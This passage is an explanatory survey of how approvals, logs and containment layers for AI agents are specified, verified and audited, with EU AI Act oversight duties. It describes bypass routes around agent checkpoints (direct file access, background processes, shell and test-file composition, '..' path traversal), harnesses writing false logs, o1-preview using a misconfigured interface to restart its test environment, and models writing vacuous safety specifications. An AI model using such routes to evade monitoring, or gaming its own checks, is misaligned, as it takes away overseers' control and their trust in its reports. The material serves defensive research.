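Trying every plan is feasible only for small workflows. With n people and k steps there are up to nᵏ plans, as *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015) notes. Thirty people and four steps give 810,000 plans, which a computer can check almost instantly, but a thousand people and twenty steps give 10⁶⁰. *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) recounts a proof by Wang and Li that the problem is NP-hard even if every constraint just requires two steps to have different people. The proof uses graph colouring, the problem of colouring a network's dots with a fixed number of colours so that linked dots differ. Each dot becomes a step, each colour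 becomes a person who may do any step, and each link becomes a rule that two steps need different people. A valid plan is then a valid colouring, so a fast method for all workflows would also solve graph colouring fast.

Most workflows have few steps, even in organisations with many people. Wang and Li showed that if the constraints only require pairs of steps to be done by different people or by the same person, an algorithm can solve the problem in time proportional to f(k) · nᵈ, where k is the number of steps, n is the size of the input and d is a constant. Because f(k), the part that may grow explosively, depends only on the number of steps, a laboratory can hire hundreds of people without making the check impractical. An algorithm this efficient is very unlikely to exist for arbitrary constraints on who may work with whom.

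The same methods can calculate the smallest workable team. If everyone were eligible for every step, the laboratory would need three people: two approvers and one person who both submits and assesses the file. It needs four because so few people are eligible for each step. Training Eli to approve for security would increase the number of valid plans without weakening any separation rule.

### Tying an approval to one exact action

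The formula assumes that approval events are genuine and refer to the right file and terms. When an AI agent requests a payment or a deployment, the system that carries it out needs a way to check that assumption. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for approvals that can be checked in this way. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and is not an adopted standard.

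In Schrock's example, an agent proposes to wire $2.4 million. The approval works as follows:

1. Software writes the payment as a structured record with the amount, the currency, the recipient, the agent's name and the policy that applies. It converts the record to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and computes a hash.
2. For each approver, it creates a second record that contains this hash and several other fields.
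3. The approver's device displays the payment. After the approver enters a PIN or scans a fingerprint, the device signs the second record with a key that the operator of the approval service does not have.
4. The payment system recomputes the hash from the payment it is about to make and checks the signatures. It also checks that the approvers are different from each other and from the agent. It then marks the approval as used.

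If the agent changes the amount by one cent, the hash changes and the signatures no longer match. The other fields prevent subtler substitutions:

| Field in the signed record | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hash of the policy | Using an approval given under old rules after the rules change |
| Random one-time number | Using the same approval twice |
| Expiry, fifteen minutes in the example | Using an approval long after circumstances have changed |
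| Name of the receiving system | Presenting the approval to a different system |
| Random number shared by all approvers | Combining signatures from two separate attempts |

The one-time number prevents reuse only if the payment system records which numbers it has accepted. Two payment systems with separate records could each accept the same approval once.

Schrock also maintains formal models of the protocol, which tools have checked for properties such as "no one approves their own action" and "no approval works twice". As a test, one version of a model omits the step that marks approvals as used. For that version, the tool produced a trace in which the same receipt works twice, which confirms that the second property depends on that step. The proofs don't cover the directory that records who owns each key, and one of the models covers only exactly two approvers. Separation of duties also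 can't stop two approvers from colluding or one person from registering two identities, and a signature doesn't prove that the approver understood the payment.

Software deployment needs evidence from machines as well as from people. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes an agent that is trying to put new code into production but has no authority to do so itself. It asks a central hub for permission and receives a random identifier for the request. It then collects signed statements from three services, which run the tests, manage code review and scan for vulnerabilities. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse old test results. The hub verifies the signatures and applies a Cedar policy that requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious vulnerabilities.

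The hub receives the number of approvals but not the approvers' names, so it cannot check whether the two approvals came from different people or whether one came from the code's author. The code review service must enforce both rules, so it belongs to the trusted base. A company could prove that the hub applies its policy correctly and still deploy code that one person approved twice.

Time also passes between checking an action and carrying it out. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a fact can change before its statement expires, and suggests short expiry times or a fresh check just before the action. *HGC* (2026), a design for companies that switch between AI agent providers, includes such a check. Once the host computer allows an action, it creates a right to send one specific request. Immediately before sending it, the computer checks that the authority and approval are still valid, then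 uses up the right. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar one-use right, which becomes invalid if the target, a value or the relevant state of the system has changed since the approval.

### What an audit of real approvals found

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (November 2026), Deng, Lu and colleagues tested whether approvals in existing agent software control what the software does. They ran the same task twice from the same starting point, once with Approve and once with Reject. To see which actions had taken effect, they checked copies of the business systems or intercepted requests, rather than relying on the agent's own account or another model's judgment.

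One part of the audit covered public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business tasks. From a collection of 5,606 workflows, the researchers chose 100 with approval steps they could interpret. Of these, 67 ran to completion, and 59 allowed a fair comparison between Approve and Reject. Reject stopped the action in 55 of the 59, but the action went ahead in the other four. Three of these waited for a person's decision and then went ahead whatever it was: one sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed a separate path after Reject, but that path set the item's status to "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed the problem.

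All four workflows contained an approval gate, and all four passed a check for its presence. That check corresponds to a formula such as:

publish(x) ⇒ once ask(x)

The trace "ask, reject, publish" satisfies it. A formula that requires a standing approval before publish(x) would have caught the three workflows that ignored the answer, but missed the fourth, where the harmful effect was a false status in a database. Designers therefore have to list every effect the approval is supposed to control, and the invariant has to cover them all. For the laboratory, release(f, c) should mean the moment customers can use the model, however that happens, rather than the press of the release button.

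The audit also found that the agent framework Agno acted on approvals that no longer held. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that the account kept a minimum reserve. Another authorised payment then left too little money to make the transfer and keep the reserve. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four runs with each of three AI models. In a related test, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved another. Agno made the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new instruction, again in four runs with each model. The first failure violates met(c), and the second violates stands(p, f, c). In both tests, Agno had stored a valid approval but did not check it again before acting.

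The four n8n failures make up 6.8% of the sample (95% confidence interval 2.7% to 16.2%). This doesn't estimate how common such failures are among companies, because the researchers selected workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, and public examples may be less carefully built than a bank's internal systems. The results show that these errors occur in software people share and use, and that searching for approval gates doesn't find them.

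### Approved work should also finish

The audit also found approved actions that were never carried out. The agent framework CrewAI recorded approvals correctly but, after pausing at certain points where parallel tasks meet or split, never returned to the approved step. It omitted 336 of 672 approved actions but handled all 672 rejections correctly. The 50% rate reflects the design of the test, which repeated 42 tasks under various conditions. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions went through. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a person approved two order cancellations in one reply, only one order was cancelled. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models, but approving the cancellations in separate replies worked.

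The AI models themselves made similar mistakes, leaving seven of 300 approved actions unfinished. In one case, a model cancelled one order and then asked again about another that the person had already approved. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions.

The approval formula is a safety property, so an agent cannot violate it by failing to act. Deng and colleagues compared the models with an imaginary agent that never acts. It prevented all 100 forbidden effects in their test and completed none of the 100 approved tasks. They therefore measure two obligations separately: *refusal safety*, which forbids denied effects, and *bounded authorization completeness*, which requires every approved action to finish within a fixed limit if it is still possible and permitted.

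The laboratory would need a second formula to promise that approved versions go out within two days. Write ready(f, c) for everything to the right of the arrow in the approval formula. Then:

ready(f, c) and not once release(f, c) ⇒ within 2 days (release(f, c) or not ready(f, c))

The last part covers versions that lose an approval or no longer meet their terms while they wait. As with the thirty-day deadline for decisions, a log can show a breach, but a monitor that only blocks actions cannot prevent one. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them. Such an enforcer would have to check the approval formula before causing a release, or it could act on an approval that no longer stands, as Agno did.

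Completing approved work can also conflict with using each approval only once. Suppose a payment system uses up an approval, sends the money, and loses its connection before confirmation arrives. Retrying might pay the recipient twice, and giving up might leave them unpaid. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a valid approval record does not guarantee delivery. In their design, the software retries with an identifier derived from the approval record, so the receiving bank can recognise and ignore a repeated request. Whether the money moves exactly once then depends on the bank's software, which the company that gave the approval usually cannot inspect.

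## Complete records and limits on what an agent can do

The approval formula restricts release events, so it has no effect on a release that produces no such event. If an engineer at the laboratory has the password to the public download server, she can copy version 7 there by hand, and customers can start using it. The release tool never runs, so the monitor has nothing to block and the formula stays true.

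Two other common promises have the same weakness. One is that the laboratory logs every release, and the other is that an AI agent stays within set limits, such as using only the files in its own project folder. The laboratory can prove that its release tool always writes a log entry and that the agent's file-reading tool rejects every path outside the folder. But these proofs don't cover a model that someone copies by hand or a file that the agent opens without the tool. Both promises therefore depend on *complete mediation*, the condition that every consequential action passes through the check.

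The term comes from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists it as one of eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The paper is about stored information, but the requirement applies equally well to agents. The check has to work during normal operation, start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be suspicious of software that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Agno made this mistake when it acted on an approval that the person had withdrawn.

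A checking point can't verify that every action passes through it (complete mediation), because it never receives the actions that bypass it, so the evidence has to come from outside it.

### Ways around the checking point

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an AI agent's decision can take effect, and identifies which ones a control can check from each of the usual positions. A common position is a gateway between the agent and its tool servers. The gateway checks the requests that pass through it, but the agent may also be able to open a file directly, schedule a job to run later, or start a background process that keeps running after the check. Five of the 15 paths, including these three, bypass every control outside the operating system's kernel, the core program that manages files, memory and network connections.

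A kernel monitor can in principle observe every path except actions that stay inside the agent program's own memory, but it records less detail about each action. It can record that a process opened a network connection, but not what the process sent. Its records also include processes unrelated to the agent. A laboratory that wants to stop an agent from emailing confidential test results might need a kernel monitor to find the connections and a gateway to read the emails.

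Toyoda and colleagues measure coverage by running a fixed set of actions and comparing the control's own records with the kernel's. They classify each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something else, such as a network block. This kind of test can reveal a bypass but can't show that none exists. The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other paths come from analysis, and the list of paths might also be incomplete.

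### A log with three entries

Most designs for trustworthy logs use a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the standard formula. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and H is a hash function, then:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of data before hashing them, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The laboratory's log for one release might end like this:

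| Number | Entry | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve(Amara, f, c) | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ entry 1) |
| 2 | approve(Ben, f, c) | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2) |
| 3 | release(f, c) | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3) |

To verify the log, an auditor recomputes every hash. If someone has changed "Ben" to "Eli" in entry 2, the recomputed hash no longer matches h₂. If the forger also replaces h₂, the mismatch appears at h₃, because the software computed h₃ from the old h₂. Deleting entry 2 also creates a mismatch at h₃.

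A forger who controls the whole log can instead recompute h₂ and h₃, which produces a chain that passes verification. Deleting entry 3 is easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. Both changes can be detected if someone outside the laboratory is given h₃ and later checks that the log still contains it. Then nobody can alter, remove or reorder the three entries without detection, unless they break the hash function. The outside copy also has to be recent, because it doesn't protect entries added later. In the system that Shaw tested, the operator periodically signed a summary of the log, and at times several hundred of the newest entries were not yet in any summary.

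The chain cannot detect that an event is missing if the software never logged it. When the engineer copies version 7 by hand, the log continues with the next event, and every hash matches. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as a non-goal for this reason. It guarantees the integrity of the events that reach the recorder, but not that all events reach it.

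### Gaps in the log and gaps between the log and the world

"The log has no gaps" can mean that the entries run from 1 to n with none missing and every hash correct, or that every release that actually happened has an entry. A hash chain supports only the first meaning, which software can check from the log alone. A customer who reads "complete, tamper-proof logs" probably takes it to mean the second.

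Ordinary faults can remove records from a log while its chain still verifies. Shaw gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450. The governance software approves the refund and the agent pays it, but the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the chain is one entry shorter and still verifies. Shaw reproduced this kind of loss by letting the database confirm each write before saving the data to disk. Five crashes lost seven decisions that the software had already announced, and every chain verified. Records can also be lost when several programs write to a log at once. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured silent losses of 9.66% of records with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight.

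Shaw's remedy is to save the record before announcing the decision. If the software can't save the record, it returns an error instead of an answer. This is a safety property, which the laboratory could write in the same notation as its approval rule:

answer(r) ⇒ once record(r)

Shaw tested the design in 70 runs with 155,946 requests, while crashing, freezing, slowing or disconnecting its components. A separate program compared the log with what each client had been told, and found that no announced decision was missing from the log. The tests ran on one laptop and didn't include power cuts, so they are good evidence about the design but not a proof. The guarantee also limits speed. One customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second, which is ample for a release log but may be too slow for a large fleet of agents.

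The same rule creates a mismatch in the other direction. In Shaw's runs, 287 requests had a log entry although the client never received an answer, and another 4,548 answers came after the client's two-second deadline. If the client refuses to act without a timely answer, the log will include approved actions that never happened, and an auditor who treats it as a list of actions rather than decisions will count too many.

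A more basic problem is that the software under examination usually writes its own log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied *harnesses*, the programs that pass messages between an AI model and its tools. They made one harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the rest. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 times, because the false text had not been changed since it was written.

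They also found unplanned omissions. In 19 of 28 runs with one AI model, the widely used harness SWE-agent left some of the model's tool calls out of its records. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected calls had no effect on the outside world, but an auditor would probably want to know what the agent had tried to do.

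### Checking the log against something else

The identical-records argument applies to missing entries as well as to careless risk assessments. If the laboratory can release a model without leaving any trace, its log is the same whether or not it did so. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that no sound method can confirm that every action complied if the audited party could have added a violation without changing any independent record. This holds even if the party's own log has signatures and hash chains.

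An auditor therefore needs a record that somebody else writes. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails with attachments to people outside the firm. The mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four. Something is wrong, but the two records don't show what. The agent might have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the agent's account. Zhao would leave the verdict on that email open until another record shows who sent it.

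The comparison has to run in both directions, as in financial auditing. Tracing each log entry to a delivered email tests whether the recorded events happened (*occurrence*), and tracing each delivered email to a log entry tests whether the log records every event (*completeness*). Comparing totals is quicker but weaker, because one missing entry and one false entry together leave the total unchanged. The laboratory could expose the engineer's copy by asking the company that hosts its download server for the hash of every model file there and matching each hash to a release entry.

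An outside record can be very effective at exposing altered records. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model, and checked the harness's records against it one at a time. On runs for which they had fixed all the rules in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. AI models that saw only the harness's record did much worse on a similar test, where the best of them noticed about half of the alterations.

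Numbering events can also help. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging multi-agent systems, independent witnesses number the events on each channel, so a jump from message 41 to message 43 reveals an omission. But a witness can only number the events that pass through it, and the design assumes that agents have no other channels. Zhao's gateway has the same limitation, since an agent could upload a document through a web form instead of emailing it. An independent record makes unrecorded actions harder to hide, but it still needs complete mediation of the actions it is supposed to cover.

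### Five invariants and 17 tests

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, include audit completeness among the rules that their software must always obey. They designed a language for the working rules of software teams that combine people and AI agents. Before an agent starts a task, programs called validators review it. If enough of them agree, the engine that runs the process issues a token, a signed permit without which the task can't start. The engine also keeps a hash-chained log. There are five invariants:

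| Invariant | What it requires | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| INV1, token integrity | Agents cannot forge permits | Proof on paper, random tests |
| INV2, capability boundary | Agents can use only the tools of the current mode, such as writing or reviewing | Lean proof about a model |
| INV3, non-overridable blockers | One blocking verdict prevents a permit | Lean proof about a model |
| INV4, audit completeness | Every validation, task start and change of mode has a log entry | Proof on paper, random tests of the log |
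| INV5, session resumability | A resumed session keeps earlier decisions and doesn't repeat finished tasks | Outside the main theorem |

The proof of INV4, audit completeness, is very short because the result follows almost directly from one assumption. This assumption, "engine mediation", is that every relevant operation goes through the engine and that the engine adds an entry for each. Prifti and colleagues state it openly, but a reader who sees only "audit completeness" in a list of proved invariants could easily overestimate what they proved.

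The formula for INV4 is also weaker than its name implies. It requires the log to contain an entry if an operation runs, but doesn't require the entry to describe that operation. Under a literal reading, a log with a single entry would satisfy it forever. Requiring an entry that identifies the operation would fix this, and is clearly what was intended.

The random tests check the running software instead of a model of it. Prifti and colleagues wrote 17 *property tests*. In each one, a program generates up to 10,000 random inputs and looks for any that break a given rule. The rules tested include those on forged and reused permits, the separation of tools between modes, and whether work halts when it should. The tests found no violations. For INV4, Prifti and colleagues say the tests check the log chain's integrity, which is a different property from completeness.

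Random testing can't replace a proof, because a rare failure can easily escape it. Suppose a fault appears on one input in 10,000. The probability that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

For a fault that appears on one input in a million, the probability is 99%. These figures also assume that real inputs resemble the random ones, but an attacker searches for the one input that works, however rarely a random generator would produce it. If a rule has so few possible inputs that the tests can try them all, however, testing amounts to a proof for that piece of code. Random tests are still worth running alongside proofs because they can expose bugs in the software that a proof about a model would miss.

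### Containment verification

Nobody can predict what an AI model will try, so the promise to limit an agent seems harder to prove than the promise to keep a log. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) avoids the need for prediction by proving a property of the *containment layer*, the ordinary software that receives the AI's requests and carries them out. The proof assumes nothing about the AI's intentions or training.

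The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The containment layer accepts only values of a fixed type, Action, which lists the kinds of request the AI can make and the details each one contains. The proof represents the AI as a function with no body that may return any value of this type at any time. Verification researchers call this *havoc*. The laboratory example made the same worst-case assumption by letting staff attempt any step in any order. The proof therefore covers a confused model, a hostile one and one much more capable than any today.

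At each step, the layer is in a state s, receives an action a, produces an event e and moves to a new state s′. The event is either a real effect, such as reading a file, or "no effect" if the layer rejects the request. The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that every step must satisfy. It can refer to the action and its details, the event and the two states, but not to what text means.

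Proving Π directly for detailed software is difficult, so Moon and Varshney use two models. A simple one describes what the layer is supposed to do, and a detailed one describes how the layer does it. They first prove that the simple model obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions. They then prove that the detailed model *refines* the simple one, which requires three things:

1. The two models start in matching states.
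2. Whenever the detailed model responds to an action, the simple model can respond to the same action with a matching event, and the two end in matching states again.
3. If the simple model's step obeys its policy, the matching step of the detailed model obeys its own.

The rest is an induction like Lamport's. The starting states of the two models match, and each step preserves the match. Therefore, for any run of the detailed model, whatever the AI does, the simple model has a run with the same actions. Every step of the simple run obeys the policy, so every step of the detailed run does too. Dafny checks the whole argument and also compiles the verified code into Python.

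Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents, with an interface of four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace, may call only tools on an approved list, and must stop after a fixed number of steps. If the AI asks for /project/notes.txt, the layer reads the file. If it asks for /payroll/salaries.csv, the layer does nothing, and the proof guarantees this whatever led the AI to ask.

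The exact wording of the rule still matters. The published theorem expresses the file rule as StartsWith(path, workspace root). If this compares plain text, the path /project/../payroll/salaries.csv passes, even though ".." means "go up a folder" and the path leads to the payroll. To prevent this, the software would have to resolve such paths before checking them.

### What the containment proof assumes

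The proof applies to the real world only if every outside effect available to the agent goes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption *effect exclusivity*, and it is the same requirement as complete mediation. The proof doesn't cover direct Python calls, other file or network access outside the interface, or flaws in the operating system and hardware. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole program can reach.

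Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike one based on training, does not weaken as AI models become more capable. This is true of the proof, because it covers every action value. But a more capable model is probably better at finding a way around the interface, which makes effect exclusivity harder to maintain. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. A proof about the intended interface also would not have covered what happened in a cybersecurity test described by Prifti and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o1-preview, faced with a broken test environment, used a misconfigured interface to restart and inspect it from outside.

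The guarantee also depends on which actions the interface offers. Suppose a developer adds a fifth action, run(command), which passes any text to the computer's command line, or *shell*. Dafny could still prove that the agent performs only permitted actions, but the proof would no longer rule out serious harm, because one shell command can read the payroll file, send it to a stranger and delete the evidence. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the agent is only as restricted as the shell. To restore the file rule, the layer would have to work out what an arbitrary command will do, and Rice's theorem shows that no method can do this for every command.

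Developers can replace the shell with narrower actions, such as run_tests(), which takes no text from the AI. But they have to consider these actions together. If the agent can also edit the test files, it can write a test that reads the payroll file and then call run_tests(). Each action looks harmless, but together they are as powerful as a shell. Coding agents usually need to run the code they write, so for them most of the protection has to come from the sandbox.

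Moon and Varshney also exclude properties of content, such as truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation. An agent that reads only permitted files can still lie about what they contain. The proof would hold at every step, because the policy covers only which files the agent opens.

### Proofs about nothing

Writing the models and the proof by hand takes a lot of expert work, so Moon and Varshney had language models do it. This creates a new risk, because a language model that struggles to prove a demanding specification might produce an undemanding one. Their system applies three checks before the final verification:

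- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to read the specification and find its types consistent within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The system removes the substance of the proof, and verification must then fail. If an empty proof passes, the specification demands nothing.
- **Discrimination.** A language model inserts a plausible error into the proof, and verification must fail again.

They also tried hiding the implementation from the language model while it wrote the safety property, so that it couldn't just describe what the code already did. They ran the system with and without this barrier on two agent workflows. Every version passed all three checks and the final verification, but one contained a safety rule that did nothing.

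The workflow in question retrieves documents and is supposed to read only those on an approved list. The standard template for specifications had no field for documents. It had a field called tool_calls and the rule that every entry in it must be on a list of allowed tools:

for every i < |tool_calls|, tool_calls[i] ∈ allowed_tools

Without access to the code, the language model recorded each document in tool_calls, so the rule restricted which documents the agent could read. When the model had access to the code, it left tool_calls empty because documents are not tools. The rule then held in every state because there was never an entry to check. Moon and Varshney call this "silent abstention".

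The result is a *vacuous proof*, which succeeds because the condition it checks never applies to anything. The laboratory could make the same mistake by proving its approval formula for events named "release" when its software names them "publish". No "release" event would ever occur, so the formula would be true of every trace, including those in which nobody approved anything. The three checks missed the problem in the document workflow because the other parts of the proof were sound and failed when damaged, as they should.

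Moon and Varshney suggest also checking, for each safety rule, that the process can reach a state in which the rule has something to apply to. For the document workflow, this means finding a possible run in which tool_calls is not empty. A model checker can search for such a run, and developers should probably ask for one whenever they receive a proof of an "every" statement. However, the workflow would pass this check with a single entry, even if it recorded none of its other reads. The developers would still have to show that every read adds an entry to the list.

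## Legal duties of human oversight and the part that translates

The laboratory wrote its own approval rule, so it could keep rewording the rule until software could check it, but it cannot reword a law. The European Union's AI Act imposes oversight duties on *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. If a bank uses version 7 to assess loan applicants, the Act requires records, risk management and human oversight. Software can check some of the Act's conditions, but others depend on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable".

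These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026, though some papers from 2026 still give that date. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU rules already regulate.

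### Three articles, clause by clause

The European Commission publishes the text of the Act online, including *Article 12* on record-keeping, *Article 9* on risk management and *Article 14* on human oversight. Their main clauses divide as follows:

| Clause | Duty | What software can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(1)–(2) | The system can automatically log events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation | Each listed type of event produces a log entry | The list covers every type of event that matters |
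| 12(3) | Logs of remote biometric identification include the times of use, the database, the matching input and the people who verified the result | Every field has an entry | The named people did the verifying |
| 9(2) | Risk management continues throughout the system's life | A review followed every recorded change | The review found the foreseeable risks |
| 9(5) | The remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" | A named person recorded that judgement | The risk is acceptable |
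| 9(8) | Tests use thresholds set in advance and "appropriate to the intended purpose" | The threshold predates the test, and the result meets it | The threshold is appropriate |
| 14(4)(a), (c) | Overseers can understand the system and correctly interpret its output | A named overseer exists and has completed training | The overseer interprets this output correctly |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | The screen displayed a warning | The overseer took it to heart |
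| 14(4)(d)–(e) | Overseers can override the system or stop it, and it halts in a safe state | The controls exist and work in every state of the model | Overseers use them when they should, and the halted state is safe |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately verify a biometric match before the deployer acts on it | Two different accounts confirmed the match first | Both people are competent, and each did their own checking |

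The stop button translates best. In the notation of the approval formula, two rules cover most of it:

stop ⇒ within 2 seconds halt

act ⇒ not (not restart since halt)

The first rule sets a deadline for halting. The second forbids the system to act after a halt until someone restarts it. A model checker can test both rules in every state of a finite model, and a monitor outside the AI can enforce the second. The Act doesn't specify the two-second deadline, so the designer has to choose it and also define a "safe state". For example, halting an AI system that dispatches ambulances leaves people waiting for help, so the designer could require that a human dispatcher has received every open call. Software can check that condition, but a person has to judge whether it is enough.

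The two-person rule for biometric matches resembles the laboratory's two-approvals rule, and Article 12 requires the logs to include the identities needed to check it. The two people must also verify the match "separately". Software can hide the first person's answer until the second has entered theirs, which prevents copying from the screen but doesn't stop the two from talking. The Act also waives the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A full specification would therefore need a variable for whether the waiver applies, and a lawyer would have to set it.

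Article 14 mostly regulates design. The laboratory, as the provider, must supply a system that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand, interpret, override and stop. A loan officer could be able to do all of this and still approve every recommendation unread. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit mention of such over-reliance. As worded, the clause requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is easier to provide for than ensuring that they resist it.

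The logging duty leaves a similar gap. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody exercises. The bank could also log when the loan officer opened each file, what she looked at and what she changed. This would make careless review easier to detect, but would not record what she understood.

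Duties in other regulated industries divide in much the same way. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) gives the example of a drug manufacturer that finds a contaminated batch. Software can ensure that someone investigates the cause and that a different person approves the corrective action, but it cannot ensure that the action addresses the cause.

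### How "appropriate" becomes a number

A *proxy* is a measurable condition that stands in for a semantic property. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, use proxies to turn duties under the Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run before and after a company deploys an AI system. One of these duties, in Article 15, requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For robustness, they replace the phrase with a threshold:

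threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, an official standard. Suppose the laboratory claims that version 7 resists 95% of attacks, allows a drop of 3 percentage points and accepts a floor of 90%. The threshold is then 92%, and a version that resists 91% of the test attacks fails. If the laboratory allows a drop of 10 points, the threshold falls to the 90% floor and the same version passes.

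Paul and Nandy's software records all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them more easily than a number buried in code. The software also checks that the threshold is no lower than the floor, but the formula already guarantees this, so the check can fail only if someone enters a threshold that doesn't follow the formula. It is harder to establish whether 90% is a sensible floor for a system that helps decide who gets a loan, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement.

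The Act also requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". For a chatbot that gives advice, Paul and Nandy replace this duty with a test of eight measurable features of its answers, including how positive the advice is, how often it hedges, how many direct instructions it gives and how hard it is to read. They send the chatbot the same request many times, changing only a detail such as the customer's age or income, and check whether any feature changes significantly. In one deployed chatbot, three of the eight features changed significantly.

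A chatbot that uses the same tone with everyone but steers older customers to a more expensive loan could pass all eight tests. Paul and Nandy accept that their proxies will miss biases they don't measure. Small tests are also easier to pass, because the pass condition requires only that no difference is statistically significant, and a provider that sends fewer requests is less likely to find a significant difference. A specification should therefore fix the number of requests as well as the significance level.

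Sharma and Kunkel (2026), in *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, leave the interpretation of the law to people, who write and approve a structured record of each duty. A compiler then turns these records into checks, always producing the same check from the same record. Their example is an AI scheduler that divides computing time between two research groups, and their proxy for fairness is the relative difference:

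|a − b| / max(a, b)

If one group gets 100 hours and the other 80, the difference is 20%, and the check fails if that exceeds a declared limit. An equal split would pass even if one group had ten times as many researchers. Sharma and Kunkel call the measure a simplified proxy and say that choosing a better one is a governance decision. The published rule is also flawed because it reads the limit from the record of the decision it is checking. The service being checked produces that record, so it could always pass by declaring a limit of 100%.

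Even a precise-looking requirement can have several meanings. The staff who ran Paul and Nandy's chatbot reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers. The software calculated how many they would need to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence, and flagged 50 as far too few. One reading of this requirement is that, if 5% of answers are bad, the sample should have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

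1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ 59

Another reading is that staff should be able to estimate the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points, which can take a sample of about 370 answers. A sample of fifty is far too small for that, though it is almost enough under the first reading.

### Eighteen hours instead of 72

Paul and Nandy compared their checks with a manual audit of the same chatbot by lawyers and engineers. The manual audit took 72 hours of work and found eight problems. The software-based audit found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software flagged. On a second system, which wrote marketing text, both methods found the same four problems.

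Most of the saving comes from gathering evidence. For example, the chatbot drew its answers from a collection of 84,000 documents that staff rebuilt every week without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised its rate of false statements on a fixed set of questions from 3.2% to 7.1%. The software caught the first rebuild by comparing hashes, a purely structural check that flags the change for review without assessing whether the new documents are worse. The full set of checks before deployment takes about 45 minutes, so the company can repeat it after every change. It had previously audited the chatbot by hand only once a quarter.

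The comparison covers only two systems, and agreement between two audits can't reveal problems that both missed. The 18 hours also presumably exclude the time spent writing the 43 checks. Paul and Nandy define failures by their own reading of the Act, which courts and official standards may not share. The result is good evidence that software can take over much of an audit's clerical work, but much weaker evidence that the thresholds are right, because the people who chose them also designed the test.

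### Translations that run and are wrong

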